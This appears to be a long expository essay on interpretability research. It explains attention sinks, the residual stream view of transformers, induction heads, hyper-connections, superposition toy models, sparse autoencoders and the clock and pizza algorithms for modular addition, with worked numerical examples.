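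Xiao and colleagues averaged a Llama model's attention maps over 256 short sentences. In the first two layers, heads gave most weight to recent tokens. In the layers above, they gave heavy weight to the first token, whatever it was. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. When they replaced the first four tokens of a book with line breaks and tested a larger Llama model on it, perplexity stayed low, at 5.60, so the position of these tokens mattered much more than their meaning.

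Their explanation starts from softmax, the formula that turns a head's scores into weights. If the scores are x₁, x₂ and so on, the weight of token i is

e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …).

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because every later token has access to it. Suppose it has a weight of 0.8 and the other tokens share 0.2. Deleting the first token removes its term from the sum that normalizes the weights, so every other weight becomes five times as large. A head that had been copying almost nothing now copies a good deal from irrelevant words.

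Xiao and colleagues trained small models with a special token at the start of every text. These models needed to keep only that opening token to work normally, while ordinary models needed to keep several. Existing models that kept their first four tokens could process up to 4 million tokens, up to 22.2 times as fast as the best workable alternative.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) notes that Vig and others described the pattern in 2019 as "null attention", and that a similar observation about BERT dates from the same year. For four years researchers could see the pattern on their maps without knowing that models depended on it. Multiplying the weights by the vectors' lengths would not have revealed this, because the first token's vectors are usually short and the corrected map would make the token look unimportant. The token matters because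 it takes weight away from other words. Neither map shows this effect, which researchers found by deleting the token. Both discoveries began when a program failed, and the maps then helped researchers find the cause.

Researchers still disagree about why attention sinks form. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they stop a deep model from mixing the information in different words until the words become indistinguishable. When the team removed the token that marks the start of the text from Gemma 7B's input, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the activations at other words much more. Their account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, and in Llama 3.1 405B almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt went to the start token.

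Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace how sinks arise in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks add enormous values to a few of the first token's activations, and these stay in the residual stream until a late block cancels them. Before each block, the model rescales the activations to a standard length, which shrinks all but the enormous values to almost nothing. Every head therefore receives nearly the same input from the first token in every text, which makes that token an easy target for attention. But when they changed the rescaling, the enormous values disappeared and the sinks remained. They could also suppress the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text.

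The two findings are compatible. Removing the first token harms a model that learned to rely on it, but a model with a different design may work without it. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models in which a gate after each head can reduce the head's output to almost nothing. These models have no sinks, as one would expect if sinks are a way for a head to do nothing.

Two other results complicate the softmax explanation. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token in Mamba, which does not use softmax attention. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds that the sinks in a translation model are language tags and punctuation marks, wherever they occur, and recommends filtering these tokens out before using the weights in heat maps or anything else. *BOS Summary* (2026)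 also cites an analysis of models that handle both images and text, which suggests that the sink can carry information about the whole input and affect what the model writes.

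## The residual stream: redrawing the transformer around a running sum

An attention map shows how a head divides its weight among words, but not where the head's output goes. The head adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum that the original transformer diagram did little to emphasize. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic redrew the network with this sum at its centre. Their diagram describes nearly the same calculation as the original, so any advantage must come mostly from what it makes easy to notice.

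### The line at the side

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. Its figure has two columns of boxes, one for processing the source sentence and one for producing the translation. Each column represents a stack of six identical layers. In the first column, a layer consists of an attention box and, above it, a feed-forward box, often called an MLP, which contains neurons and handles each position separately. A thin line leaves the main path below each of these two boxes, goes around it and rejoins the path above at a box labelled "Add & Norm".

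The thin line is a residual connection, or skip connection. In the paper's formula, the result of each step is

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)),

where x travels along the thin line, Sublayer(x) is what the box computes, and LayerNorm rescales the total. The formula gives x and the box's output equal standing. In the figure, the boxes are large and the line is a detour, so it is natural to suppose that each box turns its input into something new.

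McCormick (2025), in *Patterns and Messages*, a series of blog posts about transformers, describes making roughly this mistake. For a long time McCormick thought the line meant that the network mixed a small "residue" of the input back into the output, just to make training work better. In fact the line carries the whole input forward, and the box adds an adjustment to it. Discovering this "felt like a big revelation". This is one person's recollection, and McCormick also blames the word "residual", which normally means what is left after something is removed, and a failure to study the concept properly.

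### Unravelling a network into paths

Residual connections are older than transformers. Researchers had used them to train very deep image networks, and Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, had already redrawn those. If f₁ and f₂ are two successive blocks and y₀ is the input, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

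A residual network with two blocks is usually drawn as a chain with skip connections. Veit and colleagues instead expanded the network's formula and drew it as a tree with four routes from input to output: through neither block, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. Each additional block doubles the number of routes, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ.

The two drawings are equivalent, but Veit and colleagues also made a testable claim, that the routes do not depend strongly on one another. They trained a network with 54 blocks to sort small photographs into ten categories, then deleted single blocks without retraining. Most deletions had no noticeable effect. In VGG, an older network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten blocks from the residual network left about a thousandth of its routes, but the network misclassified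 only about a fifth of the images. Errors also increased gradually when the researchers shuffled the blocks.

Veit and colleagues had noticed in early experiments that residual networks still work after losing a layer, so the new drawing may have explained this result more than it predicted it. The running sum explains it too, since deleting a block removes only one term. The number of routes is also a poor guide to what matters, because deleting one block destroys half of them and the network still works. The routes are not separate quantities either. The tree has two routes into f₂, but the output of f₂ does not split into two parts. Suppose y₀ is 3, f₁(y₀) is −2, and f₂ replaces negative numbers with zero. Then f₂ gives 1 for their sum, but 3 and 0 for the two numbers separately, which add up to 3.

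The drawing still influenced design within months. *Multi-Residual Networks* (September 2016) reproduces the comparison between a whole network and one with a deleted block. It builds on the finding that most of the training signal in a 110-layer network comes from routes only 10 to 34 layers long, and proposes blocks with several functions side by side, which add routes without adding depth.

### Decoding the sum before it is finished

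Another precursor dealt with language models directly. At the end of GPT-2, a matrix converts the final 1,600 activations into a score, called a logit, for each of 50,257 tokens, and the model then turns these scores into probabilities. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied the same conversion to the activations after earlier layers, a method now known as the logit lens. The results often made sense. For example, partway through the network, the leading candidates to follow "GPT-3, an" included "enormous" and "massive".

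nostalgebraist attributed this partly to the residual connections. Because each layer adds to what is already there, the numbers tend to keep the same meaning from one layer to the next. A network could do the same computation while rotating its activations at every layer, and the lens would then produce nonsense. Something like this does happen in practice. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features drift in how the network represents them from layer to layer.

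The first plots also misled nostalgebraist, who had made them. They compared each layer's prediction with the final one, and the input seemed to vanish after a single layer, with the predictions then moving smoothly toward the output. Two readers suggested comparing the layers with the input as well. The initial change then looked far smaller, and the network had clearly preserved some words, such as the first "plasma" in a passage that repeats it. nostalgebraist added a correction explaining that it had been misleading to describe the predictions as following a path, because KL divergence, the measure used in the plots, is not a distance.

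### The line in the middle

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) drew a straight line from the input to the output. The line begins with the embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word. Attention heads and MLP layers branch off the line, and each takes its input from it and adds its output back. The 2017 diagram had drawn this path as a detour around the components. Elhage and colleagues call the line the residual stream, and describe the components as "reading" from it and "writing" to it, as if it were computer memory.

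They also separated the heads. According to Vaswani and colleagues, an attention layer joins the results of its heads into one long list, and multiplies the list by an output matrix W. This makes the layer look like a single unit. But W can be cut into blocks of columns, one for each head. If r₁ and r₂ are the results of two heads, and W₁ and W₂ are their blocks, the ordinary rules of matrix multiplication give

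[W₁ W₂] [r₁; r₂] = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂.

For example, if the first head's result is 0.5 and its output weights are (2, 0), it contributes (1, 0). If the second head's result is 1 and its weights are (0, 2), it contributes (0, 2). These add up to (1, 2). The joined version multiplies the list (0.5, 1) by a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), which also gives (1, 2). Elhage and colleagues note that programmers prefer the joined version because one large multiplication runs faster. The older description therefore comes from efficient code, not from any finding that the heads work as a unit.

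Suppose the stream holds (1, 1) before these heads add to it, and the score of the word "cat" is the first number minus the second. The output direction for "cat" is then (1, −1), and each contribution has its own effect on the score:

| Source | Added to the stream | Effect on the score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| First head | (1, 0) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Second head | (0, 2) | 0 − 2 = −2 |
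| Total | (2, 3) | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The layer's joined output, (1, 2), shows only that attention lowered the score by 1. The separate rows show that one head raised the score and the other lowered it by more. These numbers were all available before, but nothing in the older description prompted anyone to make this table.

### Connections without a line

An early layer can also directly affect a much later one. Suppose a neuron in an early layer adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the stream, and a neuron in a much later layer multiplies the stream by the weights (3, −1). The strength of their connection is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1. If the later neuron's weights were (2, −1), the strength would be zero. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. The program doesn't store them, and neither drawing has a line for them, but anyone can calculate them from the stored weights.

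The same arithmetic turns a chain of layers into a sum of paths. If one layer adds 2 times its input and the next adds 3 times its input, together they multiply the original number by (1 + 2)(1 + 3) = 12. Expanding the product gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 6, with 1 for the path around both layers, 2 and 3 for the paths through one layer each, and 6 for the path through both. These correspond to Veit and colleagues' four routes, except that here each route is a separate quantity. The expansion works only if the layers are linear, meaning that they only multiply their inputs by fixed numbers and add the results. Elhage and colleagues met this condition by studying models without MLPs and treating the attention weights as fixed, as if they had run the model once and recorded the weights.

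The path that skips every layer uses only the current word, so it can represent only which words tend to follow it, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each attention head in a one-layer model adds a path that adjusts the prediction using one earlier word.

Regrouping a head's matrices helps show what its path does. In the usual description, a head multiplies the current word's activations by a query matrix and each earlier word's by a key matrix, then compares the results to set the attention weights. It uses a value matrix to extract what it copies and its block of the output matrix to add this to the stream. When Elhage and colleagues multiplied everything out, the query and key matrices appeared only as one product, and the value and output matrices only as another. They call these products the query-key (QK) and output-value (OV) circuits. The QK circuit determines which words the head copies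 from, and the OV circuit determines how the copying affects the output.

This split led to a prediction about mistakes. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit depends on "keep" and the current word, "in" or "at". The OV circuit depends on "keep" and the candidate for the next word. Neither depends on all three words, so the head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of trained models. An attention map would not reveal them, because it would show only a strong weight on "keep".

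Even in this form, a one-layer model is hard to grasp. With a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, the table for a single OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to that of someone who knows what it means to query a large database.

### Induction heads

In models with two layers, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first has added to the stream. Elhage and colleagues found that their small models used this mainly to continue repeated text. Take "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where a sensible next word is "sat":

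1. At "sat", a head in the first layer gives most of its weight to the previous word, and adds a record of "cat" to the stream.
2. At the second "cat", a head in the second layer scores earlier positions by how well their record of the preceding word matches "cat". The position of "sat" gets the highest score.
3. The second head copies from that position, which raises the score for "sat" as the next word.

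They named the second kind of head an induction head. To test their explanation, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help with random tokens, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

The case also shows the limits of attention maps. The induction head's map is informative because it highlights the word the model is about to repeat. The first head's map shows weight on the previous word at every position, but it doesn't show that another head uses the result.

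Other terms of the expansion mattered less. A "virtual attention head" is a path that copies information through two heads in succession. Elhage and colleagues found these paths theoretically elegant, but could not switch one off directly because they exist only in the expanded equations. Instead, they ran the model several times, substituting outputs saved from earlier runs to limit how many heads a path could go through. In the two-layer model, the virtual heads improved predictions very little.

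Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that similar heads account for most in-context learning, the tendency of a model to predict better the further it gets into a text. They studied 34 transformers during training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. The heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at a different time too. They rate the evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models.

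### The drawing, the algebra and the software

Elhage and colleagues credit their progress to describing transformers "in a new but mathematically equivalent way", which they say revealed structure that had been harder to observe. But their new approach included algebra and software as well as a drawing.

The separate contributions and paths depend on the algebra, but most of it was not new. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that Dong and others had already derived the same expansion into paths while studying what attention networks can express. Having the equations was therefore not enough to make someone look for induction heads. But Dong and colleagues also had a different aim, so this does not establish that a drawing made the difference.

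McCormick seems to have arrived at the additive view through algebra, by merging each head's matrices. McCormick recalls wondering whether this was a big discovery, and learning only later that interpretability researchers already used the same ideas. The old drawing had made the additive view harder to see, but in this case the new drawing came after the insight. It was a good way to organize the idea and explain it to others.

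Elhage and colleagues built a software library for looking inside models, which they call crucial, and an internal website where they could edit a text and see the activations change. They describe the website as "very important to the evolution of our thinking", though it does not appear in the article. At least part of their picture of the stream came from experiments. One member of the team had found neurons that seemed to delete information from the running sum, and this encouraged the group to think of it as a communication channel.

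A software bug also made one diagram show a model as simpler than it was. The diagram used lines to show how strongly heads in the model's second layer depended on heads in the first, and the only significant connections appeared to lead from a single head to the induction heads. After publication, the team found a bug in the code that calculated these strengths. The faulty formula happened to respond strongly to the pattern in induction heads and filtered out other connections. The main finding survived, but in the corrected diagram two of the induction heads also depend on a head that gives weight to the last several words.

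Nobody has compared researchers who had the same equations and tools but different drawings, so how much the drawing contributed remains uncertain. There is better evidence that a drawing can contribute to misunderstanding. McCormick's account suggests that the 2017 figure made the sum easy to overlook, a mistake that is difficult to make when the sum is drawn as a central line.

### What the central line leaves out

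The new drawing differs slightly from the 2017 transformer. In the original formula, LayerNorm comes after the addition, so it rescales the whole sum at every step. *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) compares this with a design that moves LayerNorm inside the branch, before each box. Only the second design leaves an uninterrupted sum along the main line. Some of what the new drawing shows therefore came from an architectural change that researchers had made to train deeper models.

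Rescaling inside the branches still complicates the sum. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their main equations and explain in an appendix that most of it can be merged into neighbouring weights. The remaining step divides the stream by a number that depends on the whole stream. In a simplified version, the model divides the stream by its length before calculating the score for "cat". The length of (2, 3) is about 3.6, so the first head contributes 1/3.6, or 0.28. If a researcher removes the second head, the stream becomes (2, 1), with a length of about 2.2, and the first head's contribution rises to 0.45, although its output has not changed. The rows of the table therefore depend on each other. McCormick points out that a complete picture would show the normalization steps on top of the line, interrupting it.

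The models also had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and no MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues call the lack of MLPs a major weakness. MLPs apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, so the expansion into paths can't continue through them, for the same reason that Veit and colleagues' routes couldn't be separated.

The word "stream" and the plain line also suggest a pipe with room for everything. Elhage and colleagues stress that the stream does no processing itself, but they consider its capacity limited. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that the model handles this through superposition. A single line can also make readers forget that every position in the text has its own sum.

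Elhage and colleagues mention that they could have removed the residual stream from their equations by treating it as one more attention head, which copies each position to itself unchanged. They kept it separate because it behaves differently from real heads. That is a good reason, but the stream's special place in the drawing is still partly a decision about presentation.

### The stream as a moving point

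The running sum can also be drawn as a path, with each change to the activation moving a point by one step. If the two heads in the example were in successive layers, the point would go from (1, 1) to (2, 1) and then to (2, 3). The table makes it easy to ask which head lowered the score for "cat", while the path makes it easier to ask how fast the point moves, where it turns, and whether it would return after a push.

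In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) used methods from neuroscience to ask these questions about Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the 4,096 activations at the last word of 1,000 texts before each of the model's 64 attention and MLP steps. The activations changed most per step in the last third of the model. Individual activations were strongly correlated from one step to the next. They found this unexpected because rotating the stream's axes need not change the model's behaviour. But a running sum should produce such correlations along any axis if each addition is small compared with the total.

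They also plotted each activation against its rate of change from layer to layer. The curves made 10.74 rotations on average, compared with almost none when they shuffled the layers. At least part of this rotation follows from the choice of axes. Any number that repeatedly rises and falls will circle on such a plot, because the curve moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative.

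In their most interesting experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts moved the activations to different points on a two-dimensional plot of their main directions of variation, then ran the remaining layers. After moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activations tended to return toward their usual path, as if drawn by an attractor, a state to which a system returns after a disturbance. After moves at layers 0 and 31, they often ended far from it. The researchers infer that the model may correct its own errors. Their abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which is hard to reconcile with the poor recovery at layer 0. Each move also replaced the activations in all the other dimensions with their averages. Because the plot shows only two of 4,096 dimensions, a path can return to its usual course there without doing so in the full space.

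Later work has kept this picture and used it to study how activations change from layer to layer. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) treats each step between layers as approximately linear and looks for the main directions of change for a given topic. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) uses the motion between layers to study mistakes in reasoning, and finds that what the model is computing depends on the position of the activations as well as their motion.

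### Several streams, or none

Engineers have begun to change the sum itself. In 2024, Zhu and others proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several parallel ones. Each layer takes a weighted combination of the streams as its input, distributes its output among them, and mixes the streams with one another. Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found in *mHC* that this mixing could become unstable. If every layer made the signal 10 per cent larger, 60 layers would multiply it by about 300. In a model with 27 billion parameters, they measured amplification of up to 3,000 times.

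Their remedy requires that no mixing weight is negative and that every row and column adds up to 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, two streams holding 10 and 2 become 9.2 and 2.8, and the total is still 12. With four streams, training took 6.7 per cent longer. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that uses a modified version, also with four streams.

Xie and colleagues use the terms "read-out" and "write-in" for the stream, and *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) describes parallel streams that layers read from, write to and mix. Drawing the stream as a central line may have made it natural to ask whether one is enough. McCormick wondered in 2025 whether a model would do better with one stream for meaning and another for "metadata", and *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) gives different streams different training objectives.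 But shared vocabulary is weak evidence of the drawing's influence. Xie and colleagues place their design in a line of work on connections between layers that goes back to the residual networks of 2016, five years before the new drawing.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume one residual stream and do not carry over directly to these architectures. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set pairs of streams to zero, and then restored one stream of the pair. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent of the change in the model's predictions on average, while restoring stream 1 undid 67 per cent. A drawing with four identical parallel lines would not show this difference, and a standard measure of how similar the streams' activations were did not show it either.

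A second group of designs gives up the plain sum. In an ordinary transformer every layer's output enters the stream with the same weight, so each one's share shrinks as the layers accumulate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the team behind the Kimi models calls this dilution. Their alternative, Attention Residuals, lets each layer choose how much weight to give to each earlier output. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer l as

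a_l = α_(l,0) v₀ + α_(l,1) v₁ + … + α_(l,l−1) v_(l−1),

where v₀ is the embedding, the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers, and the weights α add up to 1. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a model that uses a cheaper version, which groups layers into blocks of eight. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) calls the stored outputs a memory over depth, from which each layer can retrieve individual entries.

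In such a model, the table for "cat" would need a separate version for every later layer. If the two heads were in successive layers, and a later layer put weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on the embedding and the two heads' outputs, that layer would receive (0.9, 0.4), which scores 0.5 for "cat" instead of −1. Another layer with different weights could get the opposite result from the same three outputs.

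## Arrows, polygons and curves: drawing high-dimensional space

Fernando and Guitchounts plotted the residual stream's path in two dimensions, although the stream they studied has 4,096. Anyone who draws activations has to deal with this mismatch, because a page has only two. Researchers have drawn tiny networks with only two dimensions, projected the activations of large networks onto a plane, and used software that arranges points so that neighbours stay together. Depending on the picture, a feature can look like an arrow, a corner of a polygon, a dot in a cluster or a position on a curve.

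### Five features in two dimensions

Several of the researchers who drew the residual stream as a central line next trained networks small enough to draw exactly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to explain polysemantic neurons with superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. One of their networks had to compress five numbers, each representing the strength of an invented feature, into two numbers and then recover all five.

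The network gives each feature an arrow in the plane. To store an input, it adds up the arrows of the features that are present. To recover a feature, it measures how far the resulting point lies along that feature's arrow, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. In symbols, the output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x is the list of five features, the columns of W are the arrows, b is the list of biases, and ReLU is the name of the last step.

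What the network learned depended on how often the features were present. When they were nearly always present, it stored only the two most important of the five, as arrows at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, and the arrows formed a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and the other pairs are 144° apart. If each arrow has length 1, two arrows overlap by the cosine of the angle between them, which is cos 72° = 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 for the rest. The readings before the bias are then:

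| Features present | Reading for 1 | For 2 | For 3 | For 4 | For 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With a bias of −0.31, feature 1 by itself gives an output of 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. Features 1 and 2 together give 1 each. But features 1 and 3 together give 0 for both, and 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent. These errors do little harm overall because they are rare. If each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 8 per cent of inputs contain two or more features.

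The pentagon also shows how a neuron can be polysemantic. If feature 1's arrow points along a neuron's axis, then features 1, 2 and 5 all raise that neuron's activation, even though they are unrelated.

Larger toy networks produced triangles, tetrahedra and a twisted cube called a square antiprism. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calculates the share of a dimension that each feature gets: 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/5 in a pentagon and 3/8 in a square antiprism. An ordinary cube would also give 3/8, so the share alone does not identify the shape. Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true", and suspected that it was at least partly specific to their toy model. Consistent with this suspicion, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that other training objectives and data produce different arrangements.

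### What changes in 10,000 dimensions

Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, or an angle of about 89.4°. A space this large has room for an enormous number of arrows nearly at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues point out that this number grows exponentially with the dimension.

The pentagon therefore gives a poor idea of interference in a large network. In the two-dimensional drawing, one unwanted feature can cancel most of another's reading. In 10,000 dimensions, a single unwanted feature has little effect, and problems come from many small overlaps adding up. If 100 other features are present, each with an overlap of about 0.01 and a random sign, the total is typically 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The pentagon is also more orderly than a set of randomly chosen arrows would be.

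The features in the polygon figures are independent, but features in a trained network are not random. Words such as "December" and "Christmas", for example, tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. They found that overlap between arrows can help. If the arrows for "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, a passage containing "December" gets a higher reading for "Christmas", which is often correct.

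They also trained networks on 12 invented features whose correlations ran in a cycle, like those of months. With fewer than six dimensions, the arrows formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension. The same data can therefore produce a circle, a set of pairs or no visible structure, depending on how many dimensions the network has.

### From arrows to a dictionary

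Someone who pictures features as arrows will want a list of the arrows. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to produce one. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary D, and training minimizes

‖x − zD‖² + λR(z),

where z is the list of amounts of each direction, all zero or positive. The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing x. The second penalizes using too many directions, and λ sets how much that counts.

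The penalty is needed because overlapping arrows allow several descriptions of the same point. In the pentagon, the tip of arrow 1 is 1 × arrow 1, but it is also 1.62 × arrow 2 plus 1.62 × arrow 5. Both descriptions are exact, so only the penalty on using more directions favours the first, in which feature 1 is present and the others are absent.

Prieto and colleagues write that the idea of superposition helped motivate sparse autoencoders. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) derive the method from the assumption that activations are sums of feature directions. Both credit the hypothesis rather than any drawing of it. Neuroscientists were already using the mathematics of sparse coding to study vision in the 1990s, and the arrow picture gave interpretability researchers a reason to apply it.

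There is some evidence that the change from neurons to directions helped people. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) had 481 participants do a version of Borowski and colleagues' task, choosing between two photographs after seeing examples for either a neuron or a dictionary direction. Participants did consistently better with dictionary directions in both image networks tested, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The directions came from non-negative matrix factorization, a related method, rather than from sparse autoencoders. People's ability to recognize a common pattern also doesn't establish that the network computes with that direction as a unit.

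Elhage and colleagues invented the features in their toy networks, which made it easy to treat features as atoms, the smallest units into which an activation can be divided. Nobody has an equivalent list of features for a language model. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not confident in any of them. They admit that the one they had in mind, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, is slightly circular.

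Bhalla and colleagues list three practical difficulties with sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders trained from different starting points learn different dictionaries, which is awkward if the entries are supposed to be basic parts of the network. Changing a single feature often has a weak or erratic effect on the output. Some features have no clear meaning when a researcher inspects them one at a time. They suspect that all three difficulties arise because many concepts lie along curves or surfaces, which a sparse autoencoder has to cut into pieces. Researchers had already found curved arrangements in much smaller networks.

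### Two algorithms behind one circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers trained on this task converted addition into rotation about a circle.

A plot of the numbers' embeddings makes this algorithm easy to guess. Such plots usually rely on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives the two-dimensional view that spreads them out most. For modular addition, this view often shows the numbers evenly spaced around a circle, like those on a clock face.

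Nanda and colleagues checked what the resemblance suggested by analysing the weights and removing parts of the calculation to see what failed. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that other networks with similar circles use them differently. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59. One kind was standard, and the other had constant attention weights, so its attention heads could not respond to the input.

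The standard network used what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network stores each number's position as a cosine and a sine, so it needs identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

These require multiplying the two inputs together, which attention can do.

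The network with constant attention instead used the pizza algorithm, which averages the two positions. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at an angle of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint between 0 and 1 is also at 15° but close to the edge, and the midpoint between 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195°. All three sums equal 1 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, which give the algorithm its name. Finding the nearest line requires absolute values, which a layer with ReLU can easily produce, but no multiplication.

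The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. In general, if w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

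When c is correct, the cosine that the formulas share equals 1, which leaves:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The scores therefore provide a test that the picture of the circle does not. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the right answer varied among sums with the same distance between the inputs, compared with its variation overall. A value of 0 would mean that the distance explains all the variation. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one.

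They also compared the effects of nudging each input. The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the inputs, so nudging either one has the same effect, while under the clock algorithm the effect of nudging one input depends on the value of the other. The two effects were 99 per cent similar in the network with constant attention and 33 per cent similar in the standard one.

Each network had several circles of embeddings, with the numbers in a different order on each. Finally, they changed the networks so that only one circle remained. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and, as expected from the formula, to zero for inputs at certain distances from each other. With three circles, its overall accuracy recovered to 91.4 per cent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

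When only one circle remained, the clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent. A researcher who had seen the circle and tested only the clock formula might have been satisfied with that result.

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to perfect accuracy, varying their widths and amounts of attention. Only 34 per cent had circular embeddings by a strict measure. The embeddings of the others formed lines or more complicated curves.

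*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) questions how different the two algorithms are. It argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from several remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 4 is 10. In both kinds of network, groups of neurons respond to regularly spaced numbers, and the groups together single out an answer. This fits Zhong and colleagues' tests, because two networks can follow the same general plan and still differ in how well they handle particular sums.

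### Maps of neighbours

PCA works well if most of the variation lies in two or three dimensions. When it does not, researchers often use t-SNE or UMAP, which map the points so that neighbors tend to stay close together. A flat map cannot always preserve distances, however. Four points in ordinary space can all be 1 apart, as the corners of a tetrahedron. On a page, three of them can form a triangle with sides of 1, but a fourth placed in the middle is only 0.58 from each of the others. In 10,000 dimensions, 10,001 points can be equally far apart. In a large dictionary of nearly perpendicular features, the features are almost equally far apart, so any flat map has to make some look closer together than others.

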